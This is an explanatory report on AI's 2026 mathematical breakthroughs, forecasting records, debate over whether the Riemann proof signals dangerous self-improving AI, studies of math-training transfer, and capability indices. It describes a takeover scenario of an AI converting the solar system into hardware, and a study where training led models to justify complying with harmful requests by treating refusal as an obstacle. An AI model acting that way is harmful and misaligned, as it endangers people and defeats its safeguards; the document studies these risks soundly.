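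The autumn's evidence on that ability is mixed. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture. She found OpenAI's paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. It had irrelevant citations, and its basic claims were scattered throughout. But when she asked GPT-6 Astra for two central claims, it pieced them together from across the paper. She also found that the proof uses a completely new kind of code (a scheme for encoding information), so the model had invented a concept as well as arranging known ones. Nobody yet knows whether that concept will prove useful elsewhere, as Bessis's definitions did.

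There are already signs that people can build on these proofs. Alpöge read an argument about the zeta function in OpenAI's October release and recognized that it was related to, but simpler than, the method he needed. By mid-November he had a proof of the full hypothesis. Roman Sauer found that two of OpenAI's solutions to very different problems both used a technique from his own papers, and concluded that mathematicians should radically expand their idea of what they do.

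On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Riemann proof about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it. Rubinstein is still writing a readable account with the help of Claude and two rival systems. By 22 November the draft was 265 pages long. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions in the language of classical number theory, but does not yet prove any of them in full.

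## How mathematical results changed forecasts and public expectations

People misremember what they used to expect, so dated, written forecasts are the best record of expectations about AI. Most of those forecasts about mathematics were too low, starting with the first systematic attempt in 2021.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group built MATH, commissioned that attempt from professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind. They gave a probability distribution for the best score on each of four benchmarks in June 2022 and the three following Junes, with prize money for accuracy (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). The record on MATH was 6.9% at the time. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva reached 50.3%, far out in the tail of their distribution.

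The miss looked bigger because Google happened to release Minerva on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had waited one more day, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly optimistic. Hypermind's website also limited how much uncertainty people could express on some questions. But Steinhardt had separately paid another group, Samotsvety, to forecast the 2026 score without any such limit, and even for that date, Minerva's 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast.

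The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, the broad academic exam, and slightly underestimated it on a video test. They overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures. Some researchers had expected even less progress in mathematics than the forecasters did, and at least one told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

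The surprise improved some later forecasts. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast of the best MATH score for the following June, and the record of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, adjusted more slowly. In a 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and subject experts, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters initially gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. Models passed that level a year early.

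In November 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky compared their odds on AI winning olympiad gold by 2025, which both thought unlikely. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records forecasts of 8% for Christiano and at least 16% for Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question. They staked one "bit" of credit for good judgement. A bit is a factor of two, the ratio of the two forecasts, so someone who had trusted both equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by two to one.

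Forecasts for FrontierMath were also far off. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviews forecasts that he and others had made over 18 months. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Part of that rise came from the June audit's corrections, but the 40% was scored on the uncorrected version, so models passed Todd's 2026 forecast a year early.

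Todd gives two reasons for the error. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misread small gains. On a steady logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

### Forecasts for the Millennium problems

Forecasts for famous open problems were off by years or decades. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts. Metaculus' question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was stricter, requiring the AI to work alone and a journal to publish the result. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) and *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) collected forecasts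 from the last weeks before the Riemann proof.

| Made | By | Event | Forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 or later | 17 forecasters | AI alone solves one and a journal publishes it | Median December 2035 | Metaculus |
| December 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 | Todd |
| 2025 | LEAP experts | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps | 60% by 2040 | *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* |
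| Autumn 2026 | Superforecasters | Another Millennium problem falls by the end of the year | 10% | Williams |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Perhaps 2050 | Williams |
| November 2026 | Metaculus users | Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | 2035 | Häggström |

A median forecast of 2035 does not rule out a solution in 2026. The 17 Metaculus forecasters put about a quarter of their probability before 2030. If the LEAP experts' 60% is spread evenly over the years to 2040, each year gets about 4%, so a solution in September 2026 was unlikely but conceivable on their view. Many groups, asked different questions, were wrong in the same direction, which is stronger evidence of a general mistake than any single forecast being wrong.

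Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the 2035 forecast for the Riemann hypothesis had been in the 2040s as recently as July, and that many users leave old forecasts standing. Up-to-date opinion therefore probably favored a date somewhat earlier than 2035, but still nowhere near 2026. Claude did no better when asked about a 40-day window, putting the chance of a proof at 0.05% and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

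Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon solve major problems, a prediction Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, a page of notes on a podcast with the founders of the start-up Harmonic, gives 2029 as the date for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. In August 2026 Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, mentioned in passing that OpenAI's models would solve the hypothesis "next year".

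Todd concludes that company leaders were the only group to err mostly on the optimistic side, and only slightly. Their record looks worse outside mathematics. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent predictions, five of which had come due by September. Of those five, only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal came true. The failed predictions included AI agents joining the workforce in 2025 and AI smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five cases from a small website are weak evidence, but Todd also finds that forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP by now. AI beat the forecasts in mathematics, but people who raise all their expectations of AI by the same amount will probably expect too much.

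Within a week of the Riemann proof, traders raised the market odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% had been too low.

### Announcements and news coverage

In October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck announced that OpenAI's models had found solutions to ten open Erdős problems. This caused a row because many readers thought the solutions were new proofs, when most had been found in the existing literature. The Decoder calls the original tweet misleading. The searches were useful, but a plain description of them would probably have attracted little attention. The backlash gave people a good reason to distrust the next such claim, shortly before such claims began to be true. Bubeck later counted more than ten new solutions worth publishing.

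Levent Alpöge's announcement of the Jacobian counterexample in July 2026 was careless in a different way. He posted it on social media during the World Cup final, and later agreed with critics that he had botched the write-up. This did less harm, because other people could check the result for themselves. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, mathematicians had verified it by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. Quanta Magazine was more cautious and said that a consensus would take time, but quoted a mathematician who had done the necessary computations himself. (The headline on Roytburg's article called the problem "century-old", which rounds up from 87 years.)

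In August there was a false alarm about the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude soon stopped and worked instead on a related question, what proportion of the zeta function's zeros lie on the line where Riemann expected all of them to be. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% do, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2% after 650 failed ideas.

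Even 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because it would still allow exceptions. In the same sense, 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, since squares become ever rarer among larger numbers, yet there are infinitely many squares. Howlett's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* made this clear two days after the announcement. The mathematician James Maynard told Howlett there was "no pathway" from these methods to the hypothesis, and praised the company for its restraint. Anthropic had itself written that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis.

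Howlett wrote that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier, and three months later Alpöge and Claude had proved it. Their proof doesn't make the correction wrong, because Howlett and Maynard were judging a particular method, and the proof developed from a different argument, which OpenAI published in October. But a reader who wanted to know when AI might prove the hypothesis needed to know what the model could do, and the August result was an encouraging sign of its ability. Maynard said the problem had needed a new idea and that Claude seemed to have supplied one.

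In its October release, OpenAI listed 372 problems and claimed full solutions to about 234 of them, but some reports gave totals about three times as high as the number of claimed solutions. *Mathspocalypse now* (Barker, 2026) described 722 papers that proved or disproved problems in many fields. Häggström described 722 manuscripts that each solved a well-known and important problem, and Williams counted 706 significant results.

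Much of the coverage was about the future of mathematicians. Barker asks whether AI has made mathematics pointless and quotes Jordana Cepelewicz, Quanta's mathematics editor, who called the release "heartbreaking" for the field. Barker also quotes Scott Aaronson, who compares mathematicians to a hunter-gatherer who has spent a lifetime learning to survive in the rainforest when a resort hotel with heated pools opens next door. But Aaronson reports that people widely mocked the Association for Human Mathematics for saying that mathematicians had not asked for this work.

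By December the story had reached outlets that rarely cover mathematics. Defector, a site best known for sport, published *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026), which opens by declaring that mathematics died "last week". Its writer had been wary of the Riemann announcement, which might have been a company promoting itself before a stock-market listing. Such suspicion had been justified in October 2025. This time the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day, so readers did not have to trust Anthropic on whether it was correct.

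There is less evidence about how the wider public reacted to these results. In August and September 2025, LEAP (2025) put its Millennium question to 1,022 members of the public, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. Across all the forecasts Todd reviewed, the public and the superforecasters underestimated progress the most. A survey like this measures what people expect AI to do in mathematics, but finding out whether a proof changes what they expect of AI elsewhere would require questioning the same people before and after it.

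### A warning sign named in advance?

Yudkowsky reacted to the Riemann proof by calling the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". His argument, which Mowshowitz quotes in full, has four steps:

1. For three decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerous AI. Earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but nobody chose this one after the fact.
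2. The methods that solved it should make AI very good at anything with a definite test.
3. Making AI better is something one can test.
4. AI that is good at improving AI could therefore become a threat to human survival, and nobody can predict how soon.

Yudkowsky compares the proof to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the stockpile is not an immediate danger, but the same production line may be able to reach that level.

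The first step is partly true. Häggström quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet" and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) reproduces an earlier post in which Yudkowsky called such a proof by an AI a dangerous threshold.

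Older mentions of the Riemann hypothesis often made a different point. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a thought experiment, possibly from Marvin Minsky, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware and wipes out humanity in the process. Nick Bostrom used the same scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014). It illustrates how a harmless-sounding goal could end in disaster, not that an AI able to find a proof must be dangerous. People may also misremember which problems earlier warnings used. Häggström had planned to cite a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as another advance warning about Riemann, then found that Alexander's example was P versus NP.

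Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical computer science colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem. He has no patience with people who now deny ever doubting it and name some new feat as the real test. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a colleague who does much the same within a week of the proof, arguing that AI can't be creative because it has never posed a question as good as Riemann's.

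But Noam Brown of OpenAI had already raised that objection in August, when he said his company's model was not posing interesting new conjectures.

Naming a sign of general intelligence in advance prevents people from picking the evidence afterwards, but the sign may still be a bad one, as chess was. Those who chose the Riemann hypothesis assumed that only a very general intelligence could prove it, which is the point in dispute.

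Williams's objection to the second step is that the intelligence that proved the hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, and the same models might struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. This is a fair warning against inferring general capability from a proof, but it doesn't defeat Yudkowsky's argument. That argument covers only what can be tested, and a model that is bad at planning weddings could still be excellent at AI research.

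The third step is more open to doubt. Lean can check a proof conclusively at little cost, whereas a new way of training a large model may need weeks of testing on expensive hardware, and the result is a set of benchmark scores, with all their faults. Some parts of AI research have quick tests, such as whether a program runs faster or whether a small model learns more from the same data. The argument is strongest for those parts, but how much they can speed up AI research as a whole is an empirical question. Häggström thinks mathematical ability has much in common with skill at AI research, and points out that AI has also improved rapidly at software engineering and cybersecurity, which resemble AI research too. Williams agrees about the resemblance but says nobody knows whether faster progress will follow.

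AI companies employ experts who can steer a model, as Alpöge did for the proof, so the same kind of partnership could speed up their research even if no model works independently.

Another reply is that the hypothesis must have been easier than people thought. Nate Soares, whom Häggström quotes, accepts this and adds that much more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier to find than people think. That is a good answer to anyone who relies on a feeling that AI research is hard, but it is not evidence that such algorithms exist.

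Snider accepts that AI research may soon accelerate, but disputes that the danger has grown. He thinks it is lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act widely in the real world. Claude also worked on the problem for weeks, apparently without cheating or breaking into anyone's computers, and a system like that might be able to work out how to make AI safe. Snider's evidence for this good behaviour is thin, since he relies mainly on the absence of news to the contrary. A commenter on the post adds that the plan works only if a lasting solution to AI safety exists and is not much harder to find than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

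## Training experiments: does skill in mathematics carry over?

Researchers can test directly whether mathematical skill carries over to other work by training a model on mathematics alone and checking whether it gets better at anything else. They call such an improvement transfer. Outsiders can't train frontier models this way, so the published experiments use small open models.

Early results were discouraging. *Math for AI*, a 2024 workshop paper, drew on neuroscience studies suggesting that solving mathematical problems improves people's general reasoning, but found that training models on benchmark-style problems did little for their reasoning on other tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, extended the study to five kinds of training. A model trained on short worked solutions scored 72.4% on GSM8K, compared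 with 40.7% for a version trained without them, but it did worse than that version on six of eight tests of general reasoning. Training on long solutions that include checking and correction worked better. LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on only 817 such solutions, improved by about a tenth on graduate-level science questions and slightly more on logic questions.

In the same month, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reported an audit of more than 20 open models with strong mathematics scores. Most had not carried their gains over to other subjects, and the training method seemed to explain which ones had. Models trained to imitate another model's solutions got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, while those trained by reinforcement learning mostly got better.

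But the two groups had different starting points. Seven of the nine imitation models in the main comparison began as models that could already follow instructions well, so further training could weaken that ability. All five reinforcement-learning models began as base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions.

### One model, trained three ways

To remove this difference, Huan and colleagues trained three versions of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. Two versions learned to imitate solutions written by a larger Qwen model, one from solutions with a long chain of thought and the other from solutions without one. The team kept only solutions with correct answers. They trained the third version by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, much as DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero.

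| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation, long chain of thought | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitation, no long chain of thought | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Each figure is the average score, in per cent, on four tests. The paper gives 60.0 as the last version's average on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0. The "other reasoning" tests cover graduate-level science, programming, planning and healthcare exams. The "non-reasoning" tests cover answering questions about a passage, common sense about time, following instructions and spotting made-up facts.

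Reinforcement learning raised all three averages. Imitating long solutions improved mathematics almost as much, but more than halved the non-reasoning average.

### The transferability index

Huan and colleagues summarize each model's results in a transferability index. The relative gain on a test is the change in score divided by the old score. The index is

(average relative gain elsewhere) / (average relative gain in mathematics) × 100.

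A positive index means that the model also improved outside mathematics, and an index of 100 means that its relative improvement there was the same as in mathematics.

The reinforcement-learning version's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 13.0 to 55.7, a relative gain of 42.7/13.0 = 3.28. Its gains on the other three mathematics tests were 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, making the average 1.76. On the non-reasoning tests, it gained 1.82 on CoQA (questions about a passage), 0.14 on HaluEval (made-up facts), 0.09 on MC-TACO (time) and 0.01 on IFEval (instructions), an average of 0.52. The index is the non-reasoning average divided by the mathematics average, times 100, which gives 29.3 before the averages are rounded.

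Most of that comes from CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without CoQA, the average gain is 0.08 and the index is about 5.

The index is fragile because a small improvement counts as a large relative gain when a model starts near zero. In an extreme case from the audit, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained by reinforcement learning has an index of 76.1 on the non-reasoning tests, but about −15 when CoQA is excluded. Its CoQA score rose from 0.2 to 0.7, which counts as a gain of 250%.

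A small gain in mathematics also distorts the index, because it makes the divisor small. The imitation version without a long chain of thought lost less on the non-reasoning tests than the other imitation version, but its index is −250, compared with −41 for the other.

A single planning test also dominates the index for the other reasoning tests. The reinforcement-learning version's score on this test, ACPBench, rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Recalculating from the individual scores gives an index of about 84 for that version and 86 for the one that imitated long solutions. Without ACPBench, the indexes fall to about 15 and zero, so reinforcement learning still comes out ahead, but the transfer is modest.

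### Lost ability or the wrong format?

The base model's score of 10.7 on ACPBench is suspiciously low, because Huan and colleagues used only the multiple-choice questions, on which blind guessing should do better. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* and got a score of 54.3. Part of the apparent gain in planning therefore probably came from the model learning to give answers that the scoring program could recognize.

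The same problem may exaggerate the damage from imitation. HaluEval asks for a yes-or-no judgement, so random guessing would score about 50. The version that imitated long solutions scored 2.3, which suggests that it was failing to answer in the expected form. Qwen's own finished 14-billion-parameter model scored 90.5 on following instructions with its thinking mode off and 42.9 with it on, and its HaluEval score fell from 70.7 to 5.5. The model is the same in both modes, so these drops don't mean it lost the underlying abilities. But the imitation version without a long chain of thought also did badly on both tests, so lengthy thinking is not the whole explanation.

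In one example from the paper, the task was to repeat a request word for word and then write a resignation email. The version trained with reinforcement learning did so. The version trained on long solutions began by discussing the request, then spent over 3,000 tokens repeatedly reconsidering what the instructions meant.

Imitation trains a model to reproduce every token of someone else's solution, including stylistic habits unrelated to correctness. Reinforcement learning builds on solutions the model already writes. Huan and colleagues measured the difference by checking where the base model ranked each token that a trained version produced. On average, tokens from the reinforcement-learning version stood about one place lower in the base model's ranking, while tokens from the imitation version without a long chain of thought stood about 11 places lower. The 2026 conference version of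 *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* concludes that what matters is training a model on its own output, and that supervised learning done this way can also transfer well.

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined the difference between reinforcement learning and imitation by testing separate skills. To find the top speed of a block on a spring, for instance, a solver has to recall that energy is conserved, follow the motion, do the calculation and check the units. The team tested these four skills, and a fifth, listing possible cases, on problems that each needed mainly one skill. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept a fairly even profile across the skills. Imitation often improved calculation or checking but pushed other skills, such as following a process or listing cases, below the base model's level. Neither method carried over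 well to non-reasoning tasks, which fits an index of 5 better than one of 29. The study isn't fully independent of the paper by Huan and colleagues, because it used similar models and the two papers share an author.

### What later experiments changed

Cheng and colleagues trained the same base model by reinforcement learning on nearly the same mathematics problems, so the two studies can be compared test by test.

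| Test | Huan and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 |
| Time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 |
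| Instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
| Made-up facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 |

Both studies found gains in science, programming and planning, so some skill seems to transfer to other reasoning. The evidence for an effect on non-reasoning tasks is weaker, since two of the four scores fell in the later study. By the same formula (with one different mathematics test), Cheng and colleagues' non-reasoning index would be about 125 with CoQA and −1 without it.

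They also trained Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, on the same problems, and its scores for science and planning fell. Its mathematics scores barely improved, so there was little new skill to carry over.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simple mathematical model, in which an AI system first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that training favoured, in the same proportions as before, and drops the rest. Suppose that, on a new type of task, a system picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only B and C work. It succeeds half the time. If training in mathematics favours A and B, the system stops using C and its success rate falls to 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%. If training favours B and C, the rate rises to 100%.

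On this account, getting better at mathematics can help or harm another skill, depending on whether the same approaches work for both. Other findings are consistent with this. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made programming worse. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu et al., 2026) found that gains from training on one subject could vanish on tasks that called for a different pattern of reasoning.

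The case against imitation has weakened too. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, they saw the same poor transfer as Huan and colleagues, who had trained for one and a half passes. They continued for eight passes, and several scores outside mathematics dipped early and then recovered. The final model had improved from 37.5 to 55.1 in programming, from 44.1 to 63.3 in science and from 64.2 to 68.9 in following instructions. In a comparison using the same questions and number of updates, imitation beat reinforcement learning on all five reasoning tests, though the two methods did not use equal computing power.

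Ren and colleagues also replaced the mathematics problems with Countdown, a toy game in which a player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. The game requires hardly any mathematical knowledge, but training on long solutions to it raised the base model's AIME score from 14.7 to 41.7 and its science score from 44.1 to 53.0. Training on real mathematics problems without the long chain of thought raised them only to 17.0 and 48.3. Much of what carries over seems to be a way of working, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back, which a model can learn without learning much mathematics. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports a similar effect with reinforcement learning, where training on games improved performance in algebra.

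This persistence can also carry over in harmful ways. After training on long solutions, Ren and colleagues' models complied with harmful requests more often. The 14-billion-parameter model justified complying with excuses such as "for educational purposes" in 67% of its responses to such requests, up from 6% before training. The researchers suggest that the model had come to treat its own refusal as another obstacle to overcome.

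### From small models to frontier models

These experiments probably understate how well skill in mathematics would transfer in a frontier model. When Ren and colleagues gave four sizes of Qwen model the same training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing, the middle two gained something, and the 14-billion-parameter model gained broadly. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model also showed substantial transfer. Frontier models are probably far larger than any of these, but nobody has published a comparable experiment at that scale, and the trend may level off.

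A model's prior knowledge also seems to matter. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that models trained on mathematics failed at programming, and vice versa, but some of them had never learned from ordinary text, so they had little other knowledge to use.

Huan and colleagues also did less reinforcement learning, using roughly 1.1 million solutions, about a fifth as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

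The biggest difference is that AI companies don't train their models on mathematics alone. DeepSeek also trained R1 on general requests, and *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026) describes a way to preserve general abilities by mixing general data into the reinforcement learning. Even a little variety can help. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 in mathematics, the Qwen model scored 46.2 on AIME after training instead of 33.1, and 72.1 on planning instead of 66.1. However, the model got slightly worse at following instructions.

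Frontier models are trained on many subjects, so the losses in these experiments are a poor guide to them, but transfer is also harder to detect. If a company's new model is better at both mathematics and contract law, the mathematics training may have helped with the law, or the company may have trained the model on both. In the second case, mathematics scores would rise together with other scores only as long as companies kept training on the other subjects too.

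## Comparing mathematics scores with other tests and with paid work

Outsiders can check whether the frontier models with the best mathematics scores also do best at other things, though they can't isolate the effect of mathematics training.

Comparing scores across benchmarks is difficult because testers rarely run every model on the same ones, and a benchmark can't distinguish between models when it is too hard for all of them or when nearly all of them score close to the maximum. To address this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, fitted one statistical model to scores from about 40 benchmarks and 200 AI models. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each AI model a single score.

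### One number for many tests

The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each AI model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises further, the expected score approaches 100% along an S-shaped curve, and the slope sets how steep the curve is.

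WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids, both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966, so the model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.966)), or 72%. On WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368, so its expected score is 59%.

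| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore better separates models near its difficulty level, but it saturates sooner.

Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores it has collected. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

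The ECI also has versions for single subjects. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the Math-ECI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability from mathematics benchmarks alone. The SWE-ECI does the same for software engineering. A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160, and less well in other areas.

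The subject versions can't show whether AI as a whole has improved faster in mathematics than in software. The method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they are useful only for comparing models.

### Why scores rise together

A single number can summarize so many tests only because their scores are highly correlated, even across subjects. Epoch AI offers two possible explanations. Models may have an underlying general ability, somewhat like IQ in people, which might be the length of text over which they can keep reasoning coherently. Or the correlation may have no deeper cause than companies working on many subjects separately, for example by buying training data for each, and making sure that every new model improves in all of them.

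The correlation can't show which explanation is right, because both predict a high one. Suppose that mathematics and law are unrelated skills, but developers raise scores in both by 15 points a year, and individual models scatter independently around each trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. Over three years of steady releases, the trend contributes a variance of 45²/12 ≈ 169 and the scatter adds 9. The correlation between the two subjects is then 169/178, or about 0.95, even though it is zero among models released on the same day.

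A better test is whether, among models from the same period, the one that is strongest in mathematics is also strongest in other areas. The general index can't show this because it is designed to give each model a single score. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces that score with four and adds nine levels of human test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts. On its "Fluid Intelligence" axis, models have probably passed the average person but not the experts. The exact comparison with people is uncertain, because four of the ten runs of the analysis reached a second solution that placed the human levels slightly differently.

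### Mathematics against software

In September 2026, different models led in mathematics and software. Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but led in software with 167.

Anthropic's models had shown this pattern for years. Barry (2026), in *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math*, found that most generations did better in software, and worse in mathematics, than their overall scores would suggest. The mathematics gap may have been closing, since it was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A single general ability would not easily explain why one company's models kept the same strengths and weaknesses across generations, so a developer's choices about what to train on seem to matter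 too.

These gaps are small compared with the general rise. Tech Jacks Solutions reports Epoch AI's estimate that the best models have gained about 15.5 ECI points a year since early 2024, up from 8.2 a year before that. The 16 points between GPT-5 and Astra, released 13 months apart, imply about the same pace. At that rate, the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores equals less than five months of progress, and the three points by which it trails Fable 5.1 in software equal about ten weeks.

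A six-point gain can still look large on a single test. By the formula, it could raise a model's score from 35% to 65% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, but only from 44% to 56% on one like WeirdML.

Smaller gaps may be noise, because a subject score can be based on as few as two benchmarks and the general scores change as new results come in. Fable 5.1 had an ECI of 164 in mid-September. By 23 October its ECI was 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), who reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's new Gemini 4 Argon had tied it.

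A mathematics score is therefore a good guide to a model's generation, and so to roughly how well the model writes software, but it is little help in judging which of two rival models writes better software.

### A scale without a natural unit

Measuring the gaps in months also avoids having to interpret the size of an ECI point. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this equal spacing depends on the assumed S-curve. Under that curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on any one benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another curve might fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but change the distances between them.

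How fast models appear to improve depends on the measure. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a five-point rise corresponded roughly to a doubling of that length. If that relationship had held, a rise of 15.5 points a year would mean that task length grew about ninefold each year (2^(15.5/5) ≈ 8.6). The same progress would then look linear on a graph of ECI scores and exponential on a graph of task length.

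No calculation can establish which graph is right, so *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones instead of combining them into one number, and putting sample outputs side by side to show how much better a model has become. The mathematical results of 2026 suit this approach well. A milestone such as "proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance" needs no unit, but it is no easier than a score to convert into a forecast about accountancy.

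### Work that a client has to accept

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests work that is less like mathematics than software is. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, worth more than $140,000. Human judges compare an AI agent's files with those of the professional who did the job. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

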